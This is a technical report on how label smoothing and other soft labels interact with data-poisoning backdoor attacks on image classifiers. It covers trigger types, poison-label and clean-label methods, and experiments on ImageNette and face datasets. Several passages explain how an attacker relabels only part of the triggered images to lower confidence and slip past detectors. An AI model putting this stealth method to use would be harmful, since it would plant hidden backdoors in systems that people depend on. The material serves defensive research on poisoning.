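# How soft and smoothed training labels affect backdoor attacks on neural classifiers

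## Hard labels, soft labels and backdoor poisoning

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of examples, each labeled with its correct class. Developers usually gather at least some of these examples from the web or a public dataset, and an attacker who can alter even a small share of them can plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier assign any input with a chosen mark, called the trigger, to a class the attacker picked. The classifier still handles ordinary inputs correctly.

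Classic backdoor poisoning attacks use hard labels, which put all their weight on one class. Many training procedures now use soft labels, which spread the weight over several classes, usually for reasons unrelated to security. Soft labels change what a network learns from both clean and poisoned examples. Whether they weaken a backdoor or only make it harder to detect depends a good deal on who softened the labels.

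### From scores to a loss

For every input the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

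During training, the cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with the label q, written as one number per class:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

A hard label is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 for one class and a 0 for all others, so the sum simplifies to minus the logarithm of the labelled class's probability. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the labelled one and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss over the whole training set.

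With a hard label, this process has no natural stopping point, because the loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, pointed out that training therefore keeps widening the gap between the labelled class's logit and the rest, and the network becomes overconfident. Their remedy was a soft label, which spreads its weight over several classes.

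### Label smoothing and other soft labels

The remedy goes by the name of label smoothing. It mixes the hard label y with the uniform distribution over the C classes, in a proportion set by the smoothing factor α:

smoothed label = (1 − α) · y + α/C

With 10 classes and α = 0.1, each class gets 0.01 from the evenly spread weight, and the labelled class gets a further 0.9, for a total of 0.91. Setting α to 0 gives the hard label, and setting it to 1 gives every class the same weight, so the target no longer identifies the labelled class.

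Szegedy and colleagues also interpreted the formula as a random process, which helps explain some of the attacks. Each example keeps its original label with probability 1 − α and otherwise gets a label drawn at random from all the classes. The average over many draws is the smoothed label. A dataset can therefore imitate soft labels using only hard ones, if it labels similar examples differently in the right proportions.

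Developers smooth labels partly to improve accuracy, though the gains are small. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one network's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8% using α = 0.1. Smoothing has a much larger effect on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that smoothing reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet, while accuracy hardly changed. Training on hard labels and rescaling the logits afterward calibrated the networks at least as well, so a developer who wants only calibration can keep hard labels.

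A smoothing factor of 0.1 remains a common choice, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses this fixed value. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) object in *FedLAS* that uniform smoothing addresses only overconfidence, although a network may be underconfident about some of its training examples. The factor can also be negative. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) give an example with three classes and α = −0.3, where the label becomes 1.2 for the named class and −0.1 for each of the others. These values are no longer a probability distribution, but the loss still works and actively pushes the network away from the wrong classes.

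Soft labels can also come from sources other than smoothing. In knowledge distillation, a student network trains to match a teacher network's output probabilities, with or without the original labels. A teacher might give a picture of a truck 0.90 for "truck" and 0.08 for "automobile". These probabilities differ from picture to picture and reflect which classes resemble each other. *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) therefore treats distillation as an adaptive version of label smoothing. Some developers blend two training images and their labels in the same ratio, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". Others keep the disagreement among human annotators, so "cat" gets 0.7 if seven out of ten people see a cat.

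### How poisoning plants a backdoor

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) illustrate the standard attack with a trigger made of a 3 × 3 black-and-white pixel pattern in the corner of an image. The target class, which the attacker wants the classifier to predict for images with the trigger, is "bird". Suppose one of the training images shows a horse.

1. The attacker picks the horse, along with a small number of other images, at random from the training set.
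2. The attacker stamps the pattern into the corner. The picture still plainly shows a horse.
3. The attacker changes its label from "horse" to "bird" and returns it to the training set.
4. The developer, who knows nothing of this, trains a network on the whole set in the usual way.
5. Later the attacker stamps the same pattern on a new picture, perhaps of a ship, and the network classifies it as a bird.

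The training set contains many horses labelled "horse" and a few labelled "bird", which are distinguished by the pattern in the corner. To reduce the loss on those few, the network has to respond to the pattern, and it then also responds to the pattern in images outside the training set.

Backdoor attacks need very few poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems with about 600,000 training images and needed around 50 poisoned ones for the attack to work more than 90% of the time. The damage also doesn't show up in ordinary testing. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a single bright pixel as the trigger for a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. *BadNets* assumes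 an attacker who runs the training and hands over the finished model, and who therefore has more control than one who only supplies data.

The standard attack's weakness is its labels, because anyone who looks at the stamped horse can see that it is not a bird. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, then ranked all 50,000 by the loss of a separate classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. Because wrong labels can expose an attack, researchers distinguish poison-label (or dirty-label) attacks, which change the labels of the poisoned examples, from clean-label attacks, which leave them correct.

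A clean-label attacker stamps the pattern only on real birds. Stamping alone failed when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed a 50% success rate. The network can recognise the birds by their ordinary features, so training gives the pattern little weight. Turner and colleagues therefore distorted the birds slightly before stamping them, which made the ordinary features harder to use. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, left out the distortion but used more poison, typically 20% to 40% of the target class in their tests on digits. With ten classes, 30% of one class is only about 3% of the training set. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, normally refers to the whole set, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

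Four triggers recur in the experiments:

- The BadNets patch replaces a few pixels at a fixed place, usually a corner, with a small pattern.
- The Blended trigger of Chen and colleagues mixes a faint second picture, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the entire image.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds a weak sinusoidal wave of brightness across the image; they left the labels correct, but later experiments often combine the wave with changed labels.
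- WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly along a smooth warping field and adds no foreign content at all.

The warp is the hardest of these triggers for people to see. In Nguyen and Tran's inspection test, human judges got 28% of the images wrong when the trigger was a warp and less than 8% with each of the older triggers. The original WaNet attacker also controls the training process and adds a training mode that stops the network from relying on pixel-level artefacts. Experiments where the attacker can only poison the data have to leave that mode out, so two results labelled "WaNet" may come from attackers of quite different strength.

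### What the experiments measure

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to stay unchanged, since a drop would reveal the attack.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, which is sensible because a model can classify those correctly without a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula that counts all test inputs. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% by that formula and 0% if target-class inputs were excluded. The difference hardly matters when the rate is near 100%, but it does matter when researchers claim that a defence has reduced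 the rate to a few percent.

Confidence is the probability that the model gives to a class, here usually the target class on a triggered input. It is separate from attack success. Suppose that, for a picture of a horse with the trigger in its corner, the model gives 0.28 to the target class "bird", 0.24 to "horse" and 0.06 to each of the eight remaining classes. The model predicts "bird", so the attack succeeds. If every triggered picture came out this way, the attack success rate would be 100% at a confidence of 28%. With ten classes, the target class can be predicted at any confidence above 10%, as long as no other class scores higher.

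This holds whenever the system takes the top class, which is the usual rule in these experiments. Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule because face recognition systems often require a minimum probability to accept a match. They counted a prediction only if its probability was above 0.85 and treated anything lower as "not sure". Under that rule, the model in the example would have an attack success rate of zero, although its backdoor would be the same.

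Trigger overfitting is a model's near-certain response to the trigger whatever else the input contains. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, attribute it to the changed labels, which make the trigger an extremely strong feature because it has to outweigh everything else in the image. In their experiments, conventional attacks produced an average confidence close to 100% in the target class. A backdoor that produces only 50% or 60% confidence may be just as useful to the attacker and harder to find, because several detectors look for excess confidence.

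### Who softens the labels

"Training with soft labels" can refer to three different situations, and a result from one need not hold in another.

In the most familiar of them, the defender (whoever trains the model) softens every label, because they don't know which examples are poisoned. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the stamped horse's false label becomes 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for each other class, including "horse". The correct labels on clean examples lose the same amount of weight.

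The attacker may instead soften only the poisoned labels and leave the defender to train with hard labels. Most datasets accept one class name per example, so the attacker cannot write "0.6 bird". Peng and colleagues get around this by giving the target label to only some of the triggered images. If 60 of 100 horse images with the trigger are labelled "bird" and 40 remain "horse", the average label is 0.6 bird and 0.4 horse. Because cross-entropy adds up over examples, training pulls the network towards those proportions. The remaining weight goes to the true class, whereas label smoothing would spread it over all classes. The purpose also differs, since this attacker wants the target class to win only narrowly and the backdoor to go unnoticed.

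Soft labels can also come from a third party, either a teacher model that somebody else trained or a labelling service that returns probabilities. A defender who smooths labels knows exactly what the procedure added to each one, but doesn't know this about imported labels, because their probabilities vary from example to example and may already contain an attacker's influence, even if every training image is clean. In distillation, the student may never see the original labels. Müller and colleagues, for example, used the teacher's output as the only target in their distillation experiments.

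The situations can also overlap. A defender can smooth the labels of a dataset in which an attacker has already relabelled only some of the triggered images, and the network then trains on labels that reflect both changes.

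## What the loss function predicts

Some effects of soft labels follow from the cross-entropy loss by algebra alone. Part of the algebra below comes from published work on label smoothing and mislabelled data, most of which does not address backdoors. Steps without a citation are original to this report and still need testing on trained networks.

### What the network converges to

Suppose the training set contains n inputs of one kind, meaning inputs that the network treats alike. Their labels may differ, but the network gives all of them the same probabilities p, so their losses add up to

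total loss = −n · Σₖ q̄ₖ log pₖ

where q̄ is the average of their labels. This total is lowest when p equals q̄, which is why an attacker can set the network's confidence by relabelling only some of the triggered images. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, uses the same idea to define memorisation: a network has memorised an input's labels when its output probabilities match their proportions. If the developer smooths the labels, Liu's formula for the memorised output becomes

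smoothed average = (1 − α) · q̄ + α/C

The formula multiplies every class's share by 1 − α and then adds the same constant to each, so the difference between any two classes shrinks but keeps its sign. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out that the class with the highest probability therefore stays the same for any α below 1. They were writing about random labelling errors, but the argument applies equally to a backdoor. If the attacker labelled every horse image containing the trigger "bird", "bird" is still the best answer for those images after the defender smooths every label.

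Smoothing does change the model's confidence. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives a triggered horse a probability of 0.91 for "bird" and 0.01 for each other class. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, so the gap between "bird" and any other class settles at ln 91, or about 4.5, whereas with hard labels it would keep growing.

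Lower confidence could still stop the attack if the system requires a minimum probability, such as the 0.85 that Chen and colleagues used for face recognition. With ten classes, smoothing limits confidence to 1 − 0.9α, which drops below 0.85 once α exceeds about 0.17. But the same limit applies to clean inputs, so the system would reject those too.

If the system takes the top class, smoothing every label can affect attack success only through factors that the argument about averages leaves out. Training may end before the network reaches the best prediction, or the network may lack the capacity to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. The result also depends on how the network generalises to new inputs at test time.

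In one idealised case, smoothing doesn't change which class a network predicts. Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, analysed extremely wide networks whose weights barely move from their starting values, trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The output of such a network is a linear function of its training labels. Smoothing multiplies that output by 1 − α and adds a term that is equal for all classes, so the network predicts the same class as it would without smoothing on every input, including triggered pictures it has never seen. If the outputs start near zero, this holds at every step of training. Ordinary networks use cross-entropy and learn new features as they train, so any effect of smoothing on attack success must come from those differences.

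### How strongly a label pulls

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the prediction minus the label:

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so qₖ − pₖ measures how strongly a label pulls the logit upward. At the start of training on ten classes, every probability is about 0.1. A hard label "bird" pulls the "bird" logit upward by 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, and a label smoothed with α = 0.1 pulls it by 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81. This difference of 0.09 stays constant, but it becomes a larger share of the pull as the probability of "bird" rises. At a probability of 0.5 the pulls are 0.50 and 0.41, and at 0.91 they are 0.09 and zero. Above 0.91 the smoothed label pulls the logit back down.

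| Smoothing factor (10 classes) | Best confidence in the labelled class | Probability of each other class | Logit gap | Pull at a prediction of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (never reached) | 0 | unlimited | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

At the start of training, while the model gives every class the same probability, label smoothing multiplies the gradient from every example by 1 − α, whether the example is clean or poisoned. With α = 0.1, this has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 10%, so it doesn't put poisoned examples at a particular disadvantage.

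Later in training, smoothing could even help the backdoor, because it can weaken the influence of clean examples more than that of poisoned ones. Suppose the network gives horses a probability of 0.91 for "horse" and 0.01 for "bird", and has not yet learned the trigger. With hard labels, each clean horse pulls the "horse" logit upward with a strength of 0.09, and a stamped horse labelled "bird" pulls the "bird" logit upward with a strength of 0.99. With smoothed labels, the clean horse's pull falls to zero, while the stamped horse's falls only to 0.90.

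Clean-label attacks, by contrast, stamp only real birds. Once the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.91 for a stamped bird, training on the smoothed label no longer pushes that probability up. A hard label would keep strengthening every feature that points to "bird", including the stamped pattern. The training set also contains no triggered horses, so the average label doesn't determine what the network does with one at test time. Smoothing every label should therefore affect clean-label attacks more than attacks that change labels, if it affects either.

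### Why negative smoothing has no lower limit

With a negative α, the label gives the wrong classes negative weight. The consequences are easiest to see if all the wrong classes have equal logits and g is the gap between the labelled class's logit and theirs. The loss is then

L = log(1 + (C − 1) · e^(−g)) + α · (C − 1)/C · g

The logarithm is the ordinary hard-label loss, which falls towards zero as the gap grows. With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds 0.09 for every unit of gap, and the total is lowest at a gap of 4.5. With α = −0.1, it subtracts 0.09 for every unit, so the loss has no minimum. It is about −0.9 at a gap of 10 and −9 at a gap of 100. The labelled class has a weight of 1.09, so the gradient on its logit still has a magnitude of 0.09 when its probability is 1.

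*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a network's average loss on a small two-class dataset with clean labels as 0.18 with hard labels and −36.8 with negative label smoothing (α = −0.25). Large negative losses can make training unstable, so Struppek and colleagues trained for the first few epochs without smoothing and then made α gradually more negative.

If an attacker labels all triggered examples "bird", a defender who uses negative smoothing pushes the network towards ever higher confidence in "bird" whenever the trigger is present. In theory, this worsens trigger overfitting, even though the predicted class stays the same.

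With negative smoothing, the loss still has a minimum if the labels for one kind of input disagree enough that their average gives no class a negative weight after smoothing. For example, with two classes and 10% of the labels wrong, the average label is 0.9 and 0.1. Smoothing with α = −0.25 turns it into 1 and 0, the correct hard label. When Wei and colleagues added 10% label errors to their two-class dataset, the loss was 0.20 at α = −0.25 but −28.4 at α = −0.67.

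### Where the remaining label weight goes

An attacker who softens only the poisoned labels can choose how much weight the target class receives on triggered inputs. The weight needed for the attack to succeed depends on how the remaining weight is divided among the other classes.

If the rest of a label's weight is spread evenly over the other classes, the target class has the largest weight whenever its share is above 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, for example, a weight of 0.19 on the target leaves only 0.09 for each of the others. *LSP Framework* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a result close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, poisoned labels with only 0.23 of their weight on the target class still produced an attack success rate of 99.9%.

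If the rest of the label's probability stays on the true class, the target class needs more than 1/2 to be the top prediction. The same threshold applies when an attacker gives the target label to only some of the triggered images and leaves the true label on the others. If 40 of 100 triggered horses are labelled "bird" and 60 are labelled "horse", the best prediction for a triggered horse is "horse".

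The 1/2 threshold applies if the network still uses the object when the trigger is present. Suppose instead that it ignores the object and gives the same output for every triggered image. If the attacker draws these images equally from the nine other classes and labels 30% of them "bird", the average label is 0.30 for "bird" and about 0.08 for each other class. The network then predicts "bird", and the threshold is only 1/10. A network that partly ignores the object would have a threshold between 1/10 and 1/2, so an attack that relabels fewer than half of the triggered images might still work.

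If the defender also smooths the whole dataset, neither threshold changes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, an average label of 0.60 "bird" and 0.40 "horse" becomes 0.55 "bird" and 0.37 "horse", and the other classes receive 0.01 each.

### A toy model of a weakened trigger

The analysis so far assumes that the trigger is the same in training and at test time. In practice, the trigger may be weaker at test time, for instance because someone has compressed or blurred the image. A small model shows why it then matters who softened the labels.

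Take only two classes, "horse" and "bird", and define the margin as the "bird" logit minus the "horse" logit. The network predicts "bird" when the margin is positive. A clean horse has a margin of −a. The full trigger adds b to the "bird" logit, and a trigger weakened to a fraction s of its strength adds s · b. The backdoor therefore works as long as

s > a / b

The labels determine a and b. Suppose all labels are hard and training stops when the network is 99% confident on both clean and triggered horses. The margin is −4.6 for clean horses and +4.6 for triggered ones, so the trigger must add 9.2. A trigger at half strength falls just short of changing the prediction.

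Now suppose the defender smooths every label with α = 0.1. With two classes, the loss is lowest at 95% confidence, which gives a margin of −2.9 without the trigger and +2.9 with it. The trigger now adds only 5.9, but the margin it must overcome is also smaller, so the backdoor again needs half of the trigger's strength.

If the attacker softens only the poisoned labels, giving "bird" a weight of 0.6, the clean margin is still −4.6 but the triggered margin is only +0.4. The trigger adds 5.0, but 4.6 of this goes to canceling the evidence for "horse", so the backdoor fails if the trigger loses about 8% of its strength.

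| Who softens the labels | Margin, clean horse | Margin, triggered horse | Trigger strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (99% confidence) | −4.6 | +4.6 | 50% |
| Defender, all labels, α = 0.1 | −2.9 | +2.9 | 50% |
| Attacker, poisoned labels only, 0.6 on the target | −4.6 | +0.4 | 92% |
| Both | −2.9 | +0.4 | 89% |

With ten classes, the 50% figure holds exactly if the trigger lowers the true class's logit by as much as it raises the target's. If the trigger can only raise the target's logit, the strength needed increases with smoothing, from 60% at 99% confidence to 65% at α = 0.1. This increase is small compared with the effect of softening only the poisoned labels.

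The model assumes that half a trigger produces half the change in the logits, which may not hold in a real network, so its predictions need testing. Softening every label should leave a backdoor about as robust to a weakened trigger as before, while softening only the poisoned labels should make it more fragile. If so, an attacker who lowers the classifier's confidence to avoid detection would also make the backdoor somewhat less reliable.

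### Poisoned labels as label noise

An attacker's wrong labels can also count as label noise, meaning errors in training labels. Several papers have examined whether smoothing helps against label noise, and their encouraging results suggest that it might help against poisoning too.

Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones. Without smoothing, their network reproduced the wrong label on 17.9% of the mislabelled training images and predicted the true class on 39.9%. With smoothing of α = 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Smoothing also improved accuracy on ImageNet, though only from 70.9% to 71.6%.

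They explain the improvement by splitting the smoothed loss into the ordinary loss and a penalty on confident predictions. For linear models, they prove that the penalty alone is smallest when all weights are zero, so smoothing acts somewhat like weight decay, which directly penalises large weights. They leave open how far this similarity extends.

For a backdoor, smoothing differs from weight decay in an important way. Weight decay penalizes a large weight on the trigger in full, even if only 1% of the training images contain the trigger and benefit from the weight. The smoothing penalty is an average over the training inputs, so a weight that matters only for triggered images adds to the penalty only on that 1%. The penalty and the benefit therefore shrink together as triggered images become rarer, and smoothing doesn't penalize the trigger more heavily for being rare.

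Wei and colleagues derived the best smoothing factor for a given amount of noise. In their theorem for several classes, a fraction ε of the labels changes to a different class at random, and α* is the factor that would work best with clean labels. The best factor for the noisy data is

α = ((C − 1) · α* − C · ε) / ((C − 1) − C · ε)

With ten classes and α* = 0.1, the best smoothing factor is positive below 9% noise and negative above it, reaching about −0.16 at 20% noise. Random errors already soften the average label. Above 9% noise they soften it too much, so further smoothing hurts and a negative factor is needed to compensate.

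The experiments only partly match the theory. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, Wei and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.2% at α = 0.8, 75.3% with hard labels and 77.4% at α = −6, in line with the theory. But at 20% noise, α = 0.8 and α = −6 both gave about 88.9%, compared with 85.1% for hard labels. Lu and colleagues also found that negative factors helped on CIFAR-10, but the best positive factors were as high as 0.8 or 0.9. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) describes the disagreement as one about the amount of noise, with Lukasik and colleagues reporting a benefit and Wei and colleagues finding harm at high levels. This doesn't explain the success of extreme positive smoothing.

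Lu and colleagues prove that, in their idealised wide networks, a model trained with extreme smoothing on randomly mislabelled data can still have a low error on clean data. But their formula gives the same predicted class for every α below 1, so smoothing itself cannot improve accuracy in that setting. Its benefit must come from keeping the weights close to their starting values, where the formula is valid. Their measurements showed that stronger smoothing has this effect. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) also derives an optimal amount of smoothing for noisy labels, but does not establish whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean.

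None of these results applies directly to a backdoor. Wei and colleagues assume that, within a class, the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the input. If 1% of horses are labelled "bird" at random, nothing in the pictures separates them from the other 99%, and a network that learns general features of horses will predict "horse". To reproduce the errors, it would have to memorise each mislabelled picture. Lukasik and colleagues showed that smoothing reduces this kind of memorisation.

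A trigger violates the assumption completely. The share of horses labelled "bird" may again be 1%, but it is 100% among horses with the trigger and zero among the rest. The network can fit all the wrong labels by learning a single pattern, which it will then recognise in new images. A low overall noise rate therefore does not mean the network is safe. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so the noise rate is zero and there is nothing for the theory to correct.

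Liu's analysis is closer to the backdoor setting because it allows the error rate to vary from input to input. For two classes, Liu compared smoothing with loss correction, which uses known error rates to undo label noise. Loss correction gives the lower error when most of the labels observed for an input are correct, but smoothing does better when most are wrong, as they are for triggered inputs. However, Liu measures error as the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. If nine out of ten labels for an input are wrong, smoothing with α = 0.1 reduces this error from 0.90 to 0.86. That is an improvement by the theorem's measure, but a classifier that outputs the most probable class would still give the attacker's answer every time.

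## Experiments that soften every training label

Because smoothing every label leaves the order of the classes intact, only experiments can show whether it changes attack success.

### A direct test on ten ImageNet classes

Struppek and colleagues ran such an experiment in an appendix to their paper on label smoothing and privacy. Acting as the defender, they applied the same smoothing factor to all labels, both clean and poisoned. They trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer image network, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The face datasets they used in the rest of the paper have so few images per person that the poisoned models didn't train stably at any smoothing factor.

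In each poisoned training set, 10% of the images carried a trigger and the label "class 0". The BadNets trigger was a 9 × 9 checkerboard in the lower right corner. The Blended trigger was a fixed pattern of random noise, mixed into the whole image at a ratio of 0.1. The attack success rate excludes test images from class 0.

| Smoothing factor | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
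|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Clean | 81.71% | – |
| 0.1 | BadNets | 80.59% | 98.64% |
| 0.1 | Blended | 80.41% | 98.25% |
| 0 | Clean | 82.37% | – |
| 0 | BadNets | 81.17% | 100% |
| 0 | Blended | 80.31% | 95.48% |
| −0.05 | Clean | 78.17% | – |
| −0.05 | BadNets | 14.62% | 100% |
| −0.05 | Blended | 72.76% | 48.05% |

Ordinary smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered BadNets' success rate by 1.4 percentage points and raised Blended's by 2.8. Either change could be due to chance, because Struppek and colleagues report one value per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. Both backdoors still worked on more than 98% of triggered images. This fits the prediction from the loss function, and it gives a defender no reason to rely on smoothing against either attack.

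The results were also hard for smoothing to change, because with a tenth of the training set poisoned, the hard-label attacks already succeeded on 95% to 100% of triggered images. Success rates that high leave little room for an increase and would hide a moderate weakening of the backdoor. A poisoning rate at which the hard-label attack succeeds about half the time would show the effect of smoothing more clearly. The table also omits the model's confidence in class 0 on triggered images, even though smoothing should change confidence most.

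Negative smoothing had a much larger effect on the Blended attack, whose success fell by half. The loss function may explain why. Under negative smoothing, the loss keeps pushing up the logit for an image's labeled class even when the network classifies the image with complete confidence. Clean images make up 90% of the training set, so they keep strengthening the features of ordinary objects while the network is still learning the faint noise pattern. With hard labels this push fades as the network fits the clean images, and with positive smoothing (α = 0.1) it ends sooner. A weak trigger would then face the most competition under negative smoothing and the least under positive smoothing, which matches the order of the three Blended results.

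Three single values can't confirm this, and the network trained with negative smoothing on the Blended data may have learned the trigger less well simply because it learned everything less well. Its clean accuracy was 72.76%, compared with 80.31% for hard labels. Even if the effect is real, a defender would lose 7.6 points of accuracy, and the backdoor would still work on almost half of the triggered images.

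The BadNets result under negative smoothing is harder to interpret, because a clean accuracy of 14.62% on ten classes is close to guessing. A network that assigned every image to class 0 would get about 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success without learning any trigger. Struppek and colleagues don't report how many trigger-free images from the other nine classes the model assigns to class 0, which we would need to know to rule this out. Negative smoothing alone doesn't explain the low accuracy, since the model trained on clean data with the same factor reached 78.17%. The checkerboard trigger and negative smoothing may combine badly, or this run may just have gone wrong. Repeating it with several random seeds would help distinguish the two.

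Label smoothing is one of several ways to keep logits from growing too far apart. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compares others on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of flower photographs. One of them, logit squeezing, keeps the labels hard and penalizes large logits. It lowered the average attack success rate by more than it lowered clean accuracy. A penalty on how the network arranges its internal features worked better, cutting average success from 82% to 51%. Restraining a network's confidence can therefore weaken a backdoor somewhat, though label smoothing may act differently from logit squeezing. The attack success rate also depended heavily on which class the attacker targeted, which is another reason not to read much into differences of one to three points when every attack targets class 0, as on ImageNette.

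### Side effects of smoothing

Label smoothing also affects a model's ordinary accuracy, which matters to a defender considering it for security. On ImageNette without poison, α = 0.1 lowered accuracy slightly. Smoothing had the opposite effect on face recognition when Struppek and colleagues trained ResNet-152 to recognise 530 people from the FaceScrub dataset and 1,000 from CelebA. It raised test accuracy from 94.9% to 97.4% on FaceScrub and from 87.1% to 95.1% on CelebA. The gain was largest when data was scarce. With ten training images per person, accuracy on FaceScrub rose from 66.1% to 81.5%. Negative smoothing (α = −0.05) lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on both full datasets.

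Smoothing raised the calibration error of ResNet-152 on CelebA from 0.09 to 0.45, although Müller and colleagues had found that it brings confidence closer to accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time cannot be overconfident by that much, so the smoothed model must have been badly underconfident, giving its correct answers probabilities far below 0.9. On FaceScrub the error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, though it fell for one other architecture. This matters for backdoors because confidence on new images, with or without a trigger, can be much lower than the best value computed from the loss. That value, such as 0.91 for ten classes, applies to a network that fits its training data perfectly.

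#### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an unpoisoned model misclassify it. Most methods for making one follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one.

Positive smoothing gave limited protection. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, it reduced the success of a single-step untargeted attack from 96% to 70%. A stronger attack with ten smaller steps succeeded every time with or without smoothing. The success rate of its targeted version fell only from 99.95% to 92.4%.

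Struppek and colleagues conclude that negative smoothing makes models more robust, but their targeted attack results contradict this. The ten-step untargeted attack succeeded on only 13.9% of images, while a targeted attack with the same number of steps and the same limit on pixel changes forced the same model to a randomly chosen wrong answer on 98.5%. Each of those images also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly all images, and the untargeted attack failed to find most of them. Five of the six face models show the same pattern.

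The likely cause is the extreme confidence that negative smoothing produces. An untargeted attack works by increasing the hard-label loss for the true class, and the gradient of that loss is the model's probability for the class minus 1. When that probability rounds to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. A targeted attack instead raises the probability of a class that starts near 0, where the gradient stays large. A defender who judges a negatively smoothed model by one gradient-based test could therefore mistake a vulnerable model for a safe one.

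#### Leakage of training data

Struppek and colleagues mainly studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct what its classes look like. In face recognition, where each class is a person, the attacker takes an image generator trained on other faces and adjusts its input until the classifier assigns the generated face to the chosen person with high confidence. They scored the attack by how often a separate classifier assigned the reconstruction to the right person.

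| ResNet-152 | Smoothing factor | Test accuracy | Inversion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| FaceScrub | 0 | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| FaceScrub | −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 0 | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Positive smoothing made inversion easier in most tests. It raised the success rate for five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture, and for six of seven other inversion attacks on low-resolution faces. The increase was greater with little training data. On FaceScrub with ten images per person, the success rate rose from 42.6% to 60.4%.

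A two-dimensional example shows why. Struppek and colleagues moved a point from one class until the model was 95% confident that it belonged to another. The hard-label model reached that confidence at a distance of 3.23 from the nearest training point. The smoothed model was confident only close to its training data, so the search continued to a distance of 0.65 and revealed more about where the data lay. With negative smoothing, the model was confident almost everywhere except at the boundary between classes, and the search stopped after 53 steps, still far from any training point.

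Negative smoothing protected more reliably against inversion than against adversarial examples. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the protection, since inversion still succeeded 89.7% of the time against a hard-label model whose training was stopped early, at 91.7% accuracy on FaceScrub. The experimenters also tried six changes to the attack, including a different loss function and different learning rates, and the best reached 23.6%. None of the six was built specifically around the model's decision boundaries, an approach that Struppek and colleagues name as an open possibility. One existing attack that uses distances to those boundaries did equally well against negative smoothing and hard labels, at about 49%.

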